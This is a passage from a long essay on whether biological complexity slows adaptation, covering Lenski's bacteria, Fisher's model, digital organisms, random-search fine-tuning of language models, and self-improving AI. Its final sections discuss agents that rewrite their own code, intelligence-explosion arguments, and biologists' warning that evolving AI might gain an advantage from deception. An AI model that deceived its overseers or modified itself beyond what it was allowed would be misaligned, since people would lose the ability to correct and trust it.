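The power law fitted the whole record better. When fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later gains accurately, while the curve with a ceiling predicted too little improvement. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then checked the predictions against new data from more than 1,100 competitions. All nine populations they tested became fitter between generations 40,000 and 60,000, by 5.1 per cent on average. The power law had predicted 3.9 per cent, and the curve with a ceiling 1.3 per cent.

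The power law fits the original data only slightly better than the rival curve. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, refitted both curves to the individual populations and found correlations of 0.837 for the power law and 0.826 for the other curve. They also show that the choice of fitness measure can create or hide a plateau. Lenski's team divides the growth of the evolved bacteria by the growth of the ancestor in the same flask. If the evolved bacteria start using more sugar per division, the ancestor has less left to grow on, so the ratio can rise even when the difference in growth per day has stopped increasing. But in Lenski's populations, both measures give the same long-term trend. There is therefore good evidence against a ceiling near 1.70, but a much higher one could easily have gone unnoticed.

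The genomes also kept changing. In 2017 Benjamin Good and colleagues published DNA sequences from all 12 populations at intervals of 500 generations, up to generation 60,000. Helpful mutations were still competing and spreading at the end. In most populations, two lineages coexisted for long periods, so the bacteria were adapting to one another as well as to the medium. This may help explain why adaptation continued even though the researchers kept the conditions in the flasks constant.

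Yeast behaves similarly, even without lasting coexistence. Johnson, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations*, followed 205 populations in three environments. In most of them, fitness rose quickly for a few hundred generations and then more slowly, while new mutations kept spreading at a steady rate. Many of these mutations probably had no effect on fitness and spread alongside beneficial ones, since mutations that altered proteins spread about as often as silent ones, relative to the number of each that were possible. A steady rate of genetic change is therefore weak evidence of steady improvement.

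### Which mutations still help

Couce, Limdi and colleagues measured how the supply of helpful mutations changed as bacteria evolved (*Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, 2024). They inserted a piece of DNA at more than 100,000 places in the genomes of ancestral and evolved bacteria. Such insertions usually disable a gene. In one population, 6.8 per cent of the insertions helped the ancestor, 4.3 per cent helped its descendants at generation 2,000, and 3.2 per cent helped those at generation 15,000. The harmful share stayed near 20 per cent.

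Which mutations helped also changed. Only 5.9 per cent of those that helped the ancestor still helped at generation 2,000, and most of the rest had become neutral. Many were probably redundant. For example, a cell that has already shut down a wasteful process gains nothing from another mutation that does the same. Although the supply of helpful mutations shrank, earlier mutations kept adding new ones to it. About 90 per cent of the mutations that helped at generation 2,000 would have been neutral or harmful in the ancestor.

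Couce and colleagues also found a sign of entrenchment. Across all but one of the populations they could compare, more genes in total had become essential by generation 50,000 than had stopped being essential. The remaining population had duplicated a stretch of about 300 genes, and many of those genes had become dispensable.

Major new traits can still arise late. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the medium all along. A duplication had placed a copy of a transporter gene next to a switch that works in the presence of oxygen.

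### Diminishing returns

A common explanation for the slowdown is diminishing returns: a helpful mutation adds less to fitness when the organism is already fit. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* lists examples from bacteria, yeast, multicellular organisms and single proteins. For *Diminishing-returns epistasis among random beneficial mutations in a multicellular fungus* (2016), Schoustra, Hwang and colleagues collected 108 strains of a mould, each with one helpful mutation, and crossed them. The combined mutations generally helped less than their separate effects would suggest, especially when those effects were large.

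Fisher's geometric model predicts that improvement slows as organisms approach the optimum. If fitness is e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the optimum, a step of 0.1 straight towards it raises fitness by 10 per cent from a distance of 1, but by only 1.5 per cent from a distance of 0.2.

*Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* shows that diminishing returns can also arise when many genes interact. Kauffman's NK model gives a simple version of the reasoning. Suppose a mutation replaces the contributions of 10 genes out of 100 with random numbers that average 0.5. If the genome's fitness is 0.6, the average mutation lowers it by 0.01. If fitness is 0.8, the average loss is 0.03, because the replaced contributions were better. The average loss grows faster with fitness when each mutation disturbs a larger share of the genome, so tight coupling makes returns diminish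 faster.

Wiser and colleagues derived their power law from diminishing returns and competition between lineages with different helpful mutations, so the pattern does not require the computationally hard landscapes that Kaznatcheev proposed. It may not even require epistasis, because if mutations acted independently, selection would still tend to use up the most helpful ones first and leave those with smaller benefits for later. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) concludes that a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish models with epistasis from those without it.

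The curve doesn't reveal a cost of complexity either. In Fisher's model, halving the distance to the optimum reduces the share of helpful mutations exactly as much as quadrupling the number of traits. Lenski's bacteria came much closer to their optimum during the experiment, but there is little sign that they became more complex. More than half of the helpful mutations that spread early appear to have disabled genes. A fixed level of complexity could have made adaptation slow from the start, but would not by itself explain why it slowed later.

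Moving bacteria to a new environment helps separate the two causes. In *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*, bacteria short of nitrogen became 56 per cent fitter in 1,000 generations, while those in the medium of Lenski's experiment showed no significant gain over the same period. In *Conserved rod-to-spherical shape transitions in Escherichia coli through primordial experimental adaptations*, six lineages improved for about 500 generations in an unfamiliar medium and then mostly levelled off. When the researchers returned them to glucose, all six improved quickly again. This suggests that bacteria that stop improving in one environment have run short of easy improvements there, rather than become too complex to change.

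These experiments count against the idea that evolution soon comes to a halt, but they barely test Orr's cost of complexity. Testing it would require organisms that differ in complexity but start equally far from their optimum, which is hard to arrange. In the yeast experiment, for example, cells with one set of chromosomes gained more fitness than cells with two, but they also started out less fit.

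### Complex functions in digital organisms

Computer programs that copy themselves evolve quickly enough for researchers to watch complex abilities arise. In Avida, a system for such experiments, each organism is a short program that copies itself with occasional errors. Programs that perform certain logical operations on numbers receive extra processing time, so they reproduce faster.

In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used Avida to study an operation called EQU, which reports whether two binary digits are equal. The shortest program they knew of for EQU had 19 instructions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded eight simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. Populations could still evolve EQU when the researchers removed the reward for any one of the simpler operations, so no particular one was a necessary step.

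The result supports Simon's argument that complex systems evolve more easily through stable intermediate forms. It also shows that populations sometimes cross a fitness valley. In a lineage the researchers traced in detail, the mutation just before the first EQU program was harmful, but EQU did not work without it. However, the experimenters chose rewards that led gradually towards the target, and nobody knows how often such a series of rewards occurs in nature.

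In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) examined how population size affects complexity. They started 100 populations of each size with a program of 15 instructions and let them evolve for 250,000 generations. The longest genomes evolved in populations of 10 individuals (median 35 instructions) and 10,000 individuals (median 36). Genomes in small populations grew through slightly harmful insertions that spread by drift, while those in large populations grew through rare helpful insertions.

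The surviving populations of 10 individuals evolved a median of four logical operations, compared with one in populations of 10,000. But 47 of the 100 populations of this size died out, because longer genomes accumulated harmful mutations until no offspring could survive. When LaBar and Adami held the number of mutations per genome constant, none of the smallest populations died out, but the median fell to two operations. Small populations also lost their advantage when deletions were nine times as common as insertions. Many real organisms, particularly bacteria, have a bias toward deletions. In this system, copying errors limited complexity by killing populations, but the survivors became more complex than most larger populations.

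### Trends with and without a push

The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this could have happened even if evolution did not favour complexity. Life began near the minimum complexity a living thing can have, so lineages had room to spread only towards greater complexity.

Suppose lineages start at the minimum complexity and each becomes one unit more or less complex at every step, with equal probability, but cannot fall below the minimum. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about 8 units above the minimum. After 10,000 steps, the average is about 80, and the most complex of 1,000 lineages is likely to be above 300. The simplest levels are still the most common. Biologists call this kind of increase a passive trend. In a driven trend, increases are more common than decreases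 even among lineages far from the minimum.

Daniel McShea, another palaeontologist, proposed three tests in 1994 to tell them apart:

- If the least complex members of a group become more complex over time, the trend is probably driven.
- If descendants are more complex than their ancestors more often than they are simpler, the trend is probably driven, provided the ancestors were well above the minimum.
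- If a branch of the group lies far from the minimum, its members should spread about equally in both directions under a passive trend. Under a driven trend, the branch should be lopsided like the group as a whole.

McShea compared ancestors and descendants in five groups of mammals, including whales, camels and squirrels, by measuring how much the bones of the spine differ from one another. These differences did not increase significantly more often than they decreased. This suggests that mammal spines have no general tendency to become more complex, but the result may not hold for other parts of the animal.

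Cell types give a broader measure. In 1994 James Valentine, Allen Collins and Christopher Meyer plotted the number of cell types in major animal groups against the time when each group arose. The maximum rose fairly steadily, by about one cell type every three million years, with no obvious ceiling. A computer model in which the number increased and decreased at random could produce a similar rise. But the counts come from living animals, so they overstate the complexity of a group's early members if the group gained cell types after it arose.

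The trend in body size is harder to attribute to chance. Noel Heim and colleagues (2015) compiled sizes for 17,208 genera of marine animals and found that average body volume has increased about 150-fold since the early Cambrian. The largest volume has grown by a factor of more than 100,000, while the smallest has shrunk by a factor of less than ten. Random drift from a small starting size could not reproduce this pattern. Most of the increase occurred because classes of larger animals diversified more than others. Larger animals tend to have more cell types, but size is an imperfect measure of complexity, since a whale is not obviously more complex than a mouse.

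Genomes have not consistently grown or shrunk during evolution. Cells with more DNA are usually larger, so palaeontologists can estimate ancient genome sizes from the spaces that cells left in fossil bone. These estimates suggest that genomes expanded in lungfishes but were already small in many dinosaurs related to birds.

Many lineages, especially parasites, have become simpler. Myxozoans, which infect fish and worms, descend from relatives of jellyfish. Their spores have only a few cells, and one species has a genome of about 22 million DNA letters, one of the smallest known in any animal. A parasite can lose parts because its host does their work. Such cases show that selection and drift can reduce complexity, but they don't show that complexity had made it hard for the parasites' ancestors to adapt.

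### Complexity without selection

In their 2010 book *Biology's First Law*, McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon made the stronger claim that complexity tends to increase whenever there is variation and heredity, unless selection or some other constraint prevents it. They define complexity as the number of different kinds of parts, or how much the parts differ, regardless of what they do. They give the example of a new picket fence, whose pickets start out identical but become more different without anyone intending it, as one loses paint, another cracks and a third rots.

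The same geometry that makes improvement difficult in Fisher's model supports the claim. If two body segments differ in many independent traits, a random change to either one is mostly at right angles to the line between them, so it leaves them slightly farther apart. Leonore Fleming and McShea (2013) found that laboratory mutants of fruit flies, which are under weaker selection than wild flies, had more varied parts than normal flies. The law predicts a difference in this direction, but geneticists may be more likely to notice and keep a mutant with strange parts.

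Even if the law is correct and complexity rises unless selection opposes it, lineages could grow more complex while becoming much harder to improve. An increase in complexity in the fossil record is therefore weak evidence against Orr. The law also doesn't imply that useful functions will accumulate, because damage can make parts more different without making them better, as it does with fence pickets.

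### The long wait for complex life

Life existed by 3.5 billion years ago, but animals appeared only around 600 million years ago. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter suggested that such delays reflect "hard steps", evolutionary changes so improbable that each would normally take much longer than a planet remains habitable. Later writers have suggested that the hard steps include the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with nuclei, and human intelligence.

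If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance that all have happened by time t rises as t^n. On the rare planets where all of them happen within the habitable period T, the last one happens with an average of T/(n + 1) left. The steps also tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are far harder than others. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and has about one billion left, the formula suggests four or five hard steps.

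Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright challenged this argument in their 2025 paper *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They propose that complex life arose late because Earth was unsuitable until then. For example, large, active animals need plenty of oxygen, and the atmosphere had too little for most of Earth's history. Innovations that seem to have happened only once may also have happened in lineages that died out without trace, or the first lineage to succeed may have prevented later ones from getting established. Multicellular life, at least, was probably not a hard step, because it evolved many times.

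Competition could cause long waits too. *Competition-driven evolution of organismal complexity* (Ispolatov, Alekseeva and Doebeli, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which organisms can acquire a new capability that opens up new resources but cuts their birth rate by about 15 per cent. When a single species splits in two, neither new species acquires the capability. Once four species have filled the available niches, competition pushes a newly split species to acquire it. The model produces long pauses followed by bursts of diversification, although mutations in the new direction are as common during the pauses as at other times.

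The timing of the transitions gives little support to the idea that growing complexity slows evolution. About 1.8 billion years passed between the first good evidence of life and the first known complex cells, about 1.1 billion between those cells and animals, and about 600 million between animals and humans. These intervals get shorter, whereas a slowdown should make them longer. But people chose these milestones with hindsight, only along the lineage that led to humans, and choosing others could make the intervals longer or shorter.

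### What fossil rates can measure

A direct test would compare how fast simple and complex animals evolve in the fossil record. In 1975 Thomas Schopf and colleagues pointed out that complex animals can appear to evolve faster only because they have more visible features. A palaeontologist examining hundreds of details in a mammal's skull and teeth will notice more changes, and name more species, than one examining a smooth clam shell.

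Measured rates also depend on the length of time they cover. Suppose a shell grows 10 per cent longer over 1,000 years, shrinks back over the next 1,000, and keeps alternating, so that after about a million years it is again 10 per cent longer than at the start. The rate over the first 1,000 years is about 1,000 times the rate over the whole period. Two groups whose fossils are spaced at different intervals can therefore seem to evolve at very different rates even if they do not.

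Fossils also record changes in form, not gains in fitness. When the environment keeps changing, every lineage that survives must change, on average, about as fast as its optimum moves. A simple animal and a complex one that both keep up would then evolve at the same rate, even if the complex one was much worse adapted throughout. In the moving-optimum simulations of Matuszewski and colleagues, more complex organisms lagged further behind the optimum and went extinct sooner. Fossils can show extinction but not the lag. Mammal species typically last one or two million years, compared with around ten million for marine clams. This difference is in the direction expected if complexity makes adaptation harder, but mammals also have smaller populations and need more food, and palaeontologists may divide them into species more finely.

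## Blind mutation compared with gradients and deliberate design

Orr's calculation assumes that mutations arise without regard to whether they help. Engineers who train a neural network can instead calculate which changes will help before making any. If complexity itself slows adaptation, it should slow training too, but if the slowdown comes from searching at random, a better search might avoid it. One way to test this is to keep Fisher's landscape, with its single optimum, and change only the search method.

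### Three searches of one landscape

Suppose a computer program adjusts n numbers by making a small random change to all of them at once. It keeps the change if it helps and undoes it otherwise. In 1973 the engineer Ingo Rechenberg calculated how fast such a program approaches the optimum. Shir (2026), in *The Quantum Sphere*, gives the result for large n. With the best step size, 27 per cent of trials help, and the average gain per trial is about

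0.2z / n

where z is the distance from the optimum. Beyer and Schwefel (2002) point out that the time needed to get a given amount closer therefore grows in proportion to n. Halving the distance takes about 3.4n trials, or 340 for 100 dimensions and 3.4 million for a million.

These figures assume that the program shortens its steps as it gets closer to the optimum. With 100 dimensions, the best step from a distance of 1 is about 0.12 long. If the program kept taking steps of that length, 11 per cent would help at a distance of 0.5, and fewer than 1 per cent at 0.25. Rechenberg's remedy was to lengthen the steps when more than one trial in five succeeds and shorten them when fewer do.

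Natural selection is slower than this program because drift eliminates most helpful mutations, and a larger share when there are more traits. Even with ideal mutation sizes, Orr's formula implies that a population needs about 2.5n² mutations to halve a distance of 1 to the optimum, where n is the number of traits.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each dimension, that gives the direction of steepest improvement. On Fisher's landscape it points at the optimum, so one step of the right length halves the distance however many dimensions there are. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, notes that calculating the whole gradient takes at most four times as much computation as calculating the score itself. The program stores its intermediate results, then works backwards from the score to find how much each number contributed.

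| Number of dimensions | Mutations needed in Orr's model | Random trials, keeping every improvement | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25,000 | 340 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 250 million | 34,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 trillion | 3.4 million | 1 |

On this landscape, complexity slows adaptation only because mutations are random and most of the beneficial ones are lost to drift. Larger systems still take more computation to evaluate, whichever method the engineer uses.

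The factor of n remains even when a search learns from failed trials. Nesterov analysed a method that measures the slope along one random direction, then moves forwards or backwards in proportion to it. On convex problems, which have no lower peaks to get stuck on, it usually needs at most n times as many steps as a gradient method. The random step is correct on average, but its squared length is about n times the gradient's, so the method must take much smaller steps to avoid overshooting.

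### Many trials at once

One advantage of evolution over a program that makes one trial at a time is that a large population tests many mutations in each generation. How much this helps depends on how the population combines the results. With a million dimensions and 1,000 offspring per generation, Beyer and Schwefel's formulas give about 26 times the progress of a single trial if the next generation starts from the best offspring alone, and about 1,000 times if it starts from the average of the best 270. Averaging helps because each of the 270 has moved slightly towards the optimum, while their irrelevant movements mostly cancel out.

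Sex has a similar but slower effect, since each child combines the genes of only two parents. Averaging saves time but doesn't reduce the number of trials needed, because 1,000 trials produce roughly 1,000 times as much progress as one. It can also reduce the number of trials when fitness measurements are noisy.

Recombination can also help a population cross a fitness valley. Beyer and Schwefel describe a problem with N on-off genes in which the last M wrong genes must all change at once. The expected time to solve it grows as N^M with mutation alone, but for a fixed M it grows no faster than N² log N with occasional recombination. Recombination helps because two parents may have different genes wrong, and a child can inherit the right version of each.

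Modular development and gene networks shaped by past selection may also let a population search far fewer dimensions than it has traits. This helps if the next improvement lies along one of those dimensions.

### Landscapes that are steeper in some directions

Fisher's landscape falls away equally in every direction, but most landscapes are steeper in some directions than in others. This slows gradient methods, because a step long enough to make progress in the gentle directions overshoots in the steep ones. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, gives the number of steps that the ordinary gradient method needs as roughly proportional to the greatest curvature divided by the smallest, a bound that does not include n. For random trials, Morinaga (2021) found in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* that the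 convergence rate depends on the sum of all the curvatures divided by the smallest.

If one direction in a million has 10,000 times the curvature of each of the others, random search takes only about 1 per cent more trials than it would if all directions curved equally, while the ordinary gradient method takes about 10,000 times as many steps. The gradient method's advantage therefore shrinks from a factor of about a million to about 100. In general, this factor is roughly the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest one, which equals the number of directions, n, only when all directions curve equally.

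Directions that have no effect on the score do not slow either method. In Shir's example, a laser pulse has N adjustable settings, and changing them in either of two particular combinations leaves the result unchanged, so near the optimum random search is only as slow as it would be with N − 2 dimensions. If nearly all the directions in a network with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were like those two, random search might be practical there too.

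### Tuning language models with random changes

Fine-tuning adjusts a trained language model to do better at a particular task. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with billions of parameters by random search. In each round they made 30 copies of a model, added different random noise to all of each copy's parameters, and scored each copy on the task. They then added a weighted average of the noise patterns to the original model, with positive weights for copies that scored above average and negative weights for the rest.

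One task was to reach a target number by combining given numbers with basic arithmetic. Random search raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent, compared with 55.1 per cent for the best reinforcement learning result. This does not show that random search can beat an exact gradient, because reinforcement learning has to estimate its gradients from a sample of the model's answers when each answer is scored only as right or wrong. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports a smaller gap for another model on four tasks, where 300 rounds of random search beat a reinforcement learning method called GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

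In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) tuned a model with 7 billion parameters in only 15,000 trials (500 rounds of 30 copies). If every direction mattered equally, Rechenberg's formula implies that this many trials would reduce the model's distance from its optimum by less than one part in two million. If only 1,000 directions mattered, the same number of trials would be enough to halve the distance four times.

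This suggests that fine-tuning has a low effective dimension. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a model in only a few dimensions could work as well as adjusting all its parameters. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that improvement depends on a few strongly curved directions, and that their number does not grow in proportion to model size. As they predicted, small populations of random changes still included improvements as models grew from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, though they did not measure the curvature.

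The effective dimension is unlikely to be extremely low, though. Dailey and colleagues found that for long stretches every noisy copy scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. On one task, the copies ended up several standard deviations below the original. Their model implies that this gap can be at most √(d/2) standard deviations of the copies' scores, where d is an effective dimension calculated with the same formula Martin and Lenormand used for organisms. If the model is right, a gap of three standard deviations requires d to be at least 18.

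The original can improve even when every copy is worse, because some copies are less bad than others. All the noise patterns are almost the same size, so they do similar amounts of general damage, and the differences between the copies' scores show which directions are better. The average keeps this information while cancelling much of the noise. When Dailey and colleagues instead took a small step toward the best copy alone, the model improved less. With smaller changes, more copies beat the original, but progress was slower because small irregularities in the score hid the differences between good and bad directions.

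This method is closer to estimating a gradient than to natural selection, because natural selection could not spread any of the copies if all were less fit than the original. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of problems, the update approaches the gradient in high dimensions if the noise is small enough. The success of random search on language models is therefore weak evidence of how well blind mutation would work with billions of traits.

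### The side effects of random movement

Random search also makes many changes that are irrelevant to the task. Dailey and colleagues calculate that their 7-billion-parameter model moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every useful unit. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, the total change to the model from random search was 87 to 107 times as large as with GRPO.

A direction that is irrelevant to one task may matter for another, much as a mutation that helps one trait may harm others. After Hoy and colleagues used random search to tune a model on four tasks in turn, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent. With GRPO, the score rose slightly, to 78.3 per cent. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports that random search gradually damaged an earlier skill.

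Random movement can eventually undo progress on the task itself. Liang and colleagues found that scores often rose and then fell if the settings stayed the same. They attribute the decline to noise building up in the many weakly curved directions after progress along the few steep ones has stopped. In their simple model, as in Fisher's model with drift, larger populations have a smaller final loss.

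All these fine-tuning experiments started from models already trained with gradient methods. *Neural Thickets* (2026) argues that good solutions to many tasks are common near the parameters of such a model. In a small example, random changes produced useful variants after varied training, but without that training, good solutions were too far away to find. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested 300 random changes at each of several noise levels and found some that improved 12 of 18 models on school mathematics problems. None of the changes improved any model on the three behaviours that required the most precise parameter values.

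Some of these gains may not depend on finding better parameters. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left a model's parameters unchanged and added random biases to its outputs. Selecting among the resulting variants and combining their answers by vote matched or exceeded the gains from changing the parameters on most reasoning tasks. This weakens the evidence that improved models are common close to the original in parameter space, but it does not explain Qiu and colleagues' results, which came from single tuned models without voting.

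Training from scratch is probably much harder for random search. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reports training a language model this way, but only with very large populations. Dailey and colleagues trained an image classifier from random starting values with 16 copies per round, but it had only 60,000 parameters.

### Why large networks rarely get trapped

Gradients would be much less useful if following them usually led to poor solutions, as climbing does on Kauffman's landscapes. Engineers describe training as moving downhill on the loss, a measure of a network's errors, so the equivalent of a low fitness peak is a poor local minimum. Researchers once feared that large networks would have many of these.

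A point where the gradient is zero is a local minimum only if the loss rises in every direction. If each direction were independently as likely to curve up as down, about one in a million such points would be a minimum in 20 dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, almost all of them would be saddles, where the loss still falls in some direction. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that large networks resemble this picture and that their local minima mostly have low loss. Saddles can slow training but do not have to stop it.

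Good solutions also tend to be connected by paths along which the loss stays low. In 2018 two teams, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, found curved paths of this kind between networks trained from different random starting points. Hoy and colleagues followed a straight line from the model tuned by random search to the one tuned by GRPO and found no significant drop in accuracy along it, although the two methods had changed the original model in almost perpendicular directions. But both models came from the same trained model, so this does not show that a straight line would connect separately trained language models.

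These connected regions resemble biological neutral networks. Such regions are plausible in a neural network with more parameters than it needs, because many combinations of parameters can change with little effect on its behaviour. Liang and colleagues cite measurements consistent with this, which found that trained networks had a few strongly curved directions and a great many nearly flat ones.

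Engineers keep network designs that train well and abandon those that get stuck, so the evidence reflects successful designs more than large systems in general. A landscape without traps can still be slow to search. Shir notes this for laser control, and Kaznatcheev proved it for some fitness landscapes with a single peak.

### What designers can do

Designers have advantages besides gradients. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so copying errors do not limit how long a program can be. Designers can also save every version and return to an earlier one if a change turns out badly, whereas a population keeps no such record.

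Engineers can also start again. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and runs back up, a detour of several metres. The route was direct in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors and lengthened as necks evolved. Rerouting the nerve would require a large change to the embryo that still produced a working animal. An engineer could draw a shorter route, although a complete redesign may discard features that solved problems nobody remembers.

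Designers can also borrow parts more easily than evolution can. Octopuses have no blind spot because the nerve fibres in their eyes run behind the light-sensitive cells, but vertebrates cannot acquire that arrangement from them. Bacteria do exchange genes, though usually only a few at a time. Engineers introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, for translation in 2017, and others soon used it for images and protein structures.

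Designers can also accept temporary losses. Suppose an improvement needs three specific mutations, each with a chance of one in 100 million per birth, and having only one or two of them is lethal. All three would have to arise together, which would take a population of a billion about 10^15 generations on average. A designer who understands what the three changes do can make them all at once, or keep working on a prototype that is worse than the current model.

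### Choices without a gradient

Gradients help engineers set a network's parameters, but many other choices have no ready gradient. Nobody can change a line of code or a choice of research project by a millionth and measure the slope. Engineers can turn some choices about a network's architecture into adjustable numbers, for example by mixing several kinds of layer and letting training set the proportions, but this covers only the options they have already thought of. Otherwise they have to propose a change and test it, and one test may require training a whole network.

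Deliberate design also works by trial and selection, but the trials need not be blind. Experienced engineers rule out most bad ideas before testing them, and some systems use language models to propose changes to programs. On Fisher's landscape, even weakly informed guesses make a large difference. If each guess has a correlation of 0.1 with the direction of the optimum, and each step is the right length, every guess reduces the remaining distance by 0.5 per cent. About 140 guesses then halve the distance, whether there are 100 dimensions or a million. A random direction in a million dimensions typically has a correlation of only about 0.001.

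Design therefore avoids the cost of complexity only if guesses stay good as systems grow. With a correlation of 0.01, halving the distance would take about 14,000 guesses instead of 140. If larger systems were so much harder to understand that the correlation fell in proportion to 1/√n, the number of guesses would grow in proportion to n, as it does for random trials.

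## How far the biological limits apply to self-improving AI

Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so people have often used its history to predict how far AI can improve itself. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that a "complexity brake" slows research on intelligence, because each advance in understanding the mind reveals more to explain. Some think algorithms lack an ability that all organisms have, and others think the growth of the human brain suggests AI could improve very quickly.

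### Finding new uses for things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that AI cannot reach general intelligence while it runs on algorithms. (Kauffman also discovered the complexity catastrophe.) A brick can hold a door open, crack a nut or stop a car from rolling, and nobody could list every use it might have. Roli and colleagues infer that algorithms cannot deal with such uses, so only organisms can exploit new ones. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds that organisms build and maintain themselves, which lets them set their own goals.

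A program can find new uses by generating ideas and testing them, even though programmers cannot list every use in advance. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a coding agent that had only a command line and a basic file editor. The agent built itself a more precise editor, began making several attempts at each task, and used another AI model to pick the best attempt.

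More recent systems do this on a larger scale. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI models 24 hours each to improve a much smaller model by retraining it or rewriting its harness, the code that connects it to its tools. The small model at first completed no tasks on a test of operating everyday apps. GPT-6 Astra raised its completion rate to 38 per cent and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 37 per cent, both above the 33 per cent of the benchmark's reference system.

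A defender of the argument could say that these ideas were already implicit in the models' training data. But human inventors also recombine what they have learned, so it is unclear what evidence would count as a truly new use. *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* includes the related objection that a trained model's parameters already give it an internal history. Jaeger's claim about goals is harder to dismiss, since people chose the goals in these experiments. But a system can keep getting better at achieving goals that people give it, so this claim doesn't imply a limit on how far AI can improve.

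### The growth of the human brain

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks whether an AI that makes itself more intelligent gains enough intelligence to make the next improvement. He compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average and grows if each leads to more. He thinks the evolution of the human brain is evidence that the gains from intelligence do not diminish steeply.

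The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour using less energy, and brains would shrink. But our ancestors' brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that better brain designs made additional brain tissue more valuable. The increase was only fourfold, which counts against the idea that each step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

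Yudkowsky also considers how much each mutation helps. One that raises fitness by 3 per cent takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. If the typical benefit had fallen tenfold, fitness would have risen about a hundredth as fast, because only about a tenth as many helpful mutations would have survived drift and each would have added a tenth as much. He sees no such slowdown in the fossil record. Natural selection kept up its pace without foresight and without getting better at designing brains, so he expects an AI that does get better at design to speed up.

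Yudkowsky answers several objections:

- **Stronger selection.** Selection for intelligence probably became stronger as people competed more by thinking, which could hide diminishing returns. He accepts this, but replies that each mutation must still have brought a substantial benefit in order to spread.
- **Brain size.** Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He concedes that selection for larger brains has probably not been strong in recent evolution.
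- **Observer bias.** Intelligence may be extremely unlikely to evolve, since nobody is around to notice the planets where it didn't. He replies that the few million years between our ape-like ancestors and modern humans are too short to contain a plausible hard step.
- **Sexual selection.** If people preferred the cleverest available mate, a tiny advantage in intelligence could bring a large advantage in fitness. He accepts that this would weaken his argument.

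The last problem applies to any contest between rivals, not just sexual selection. Being slightly cleverer may be enough to win, so mutations could keep bringing large gains in fitness while adding less and less intelligence. An AI trying to solve a scientific problem would get no similar benefit from being slightly better than its rivals.

The argument is also weak evidence on whether complexity makes improvement harder. Yudkowsky points out that human brains look much like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. Enlarging existing parts may add few independent traits, in which case Orr's theory would predict little slowdown. The brain's history is better evidence that enlarging a good design can improve it.

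### Biologists on AI that evolves

Evolutionary biologists have recently been more concerned with what would happen if AI evolved. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in April 2026 that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Such systems might not have to wait for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares them to bacteria that copy resistance genes from other lineages. A language model could predict what ability it needs, then find and add code that provides it.

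The three researchers propose restricting which AI systems can replicate and arranging selection so that deception gives no advantage, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. Paul Rainey, who helped run the cellulose experiment on evolvability, and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could one day form a single evolutionary individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the merger of two microbes that produced the first complex cells.

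### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a simple case of evolving AI. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads records of its attempts, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

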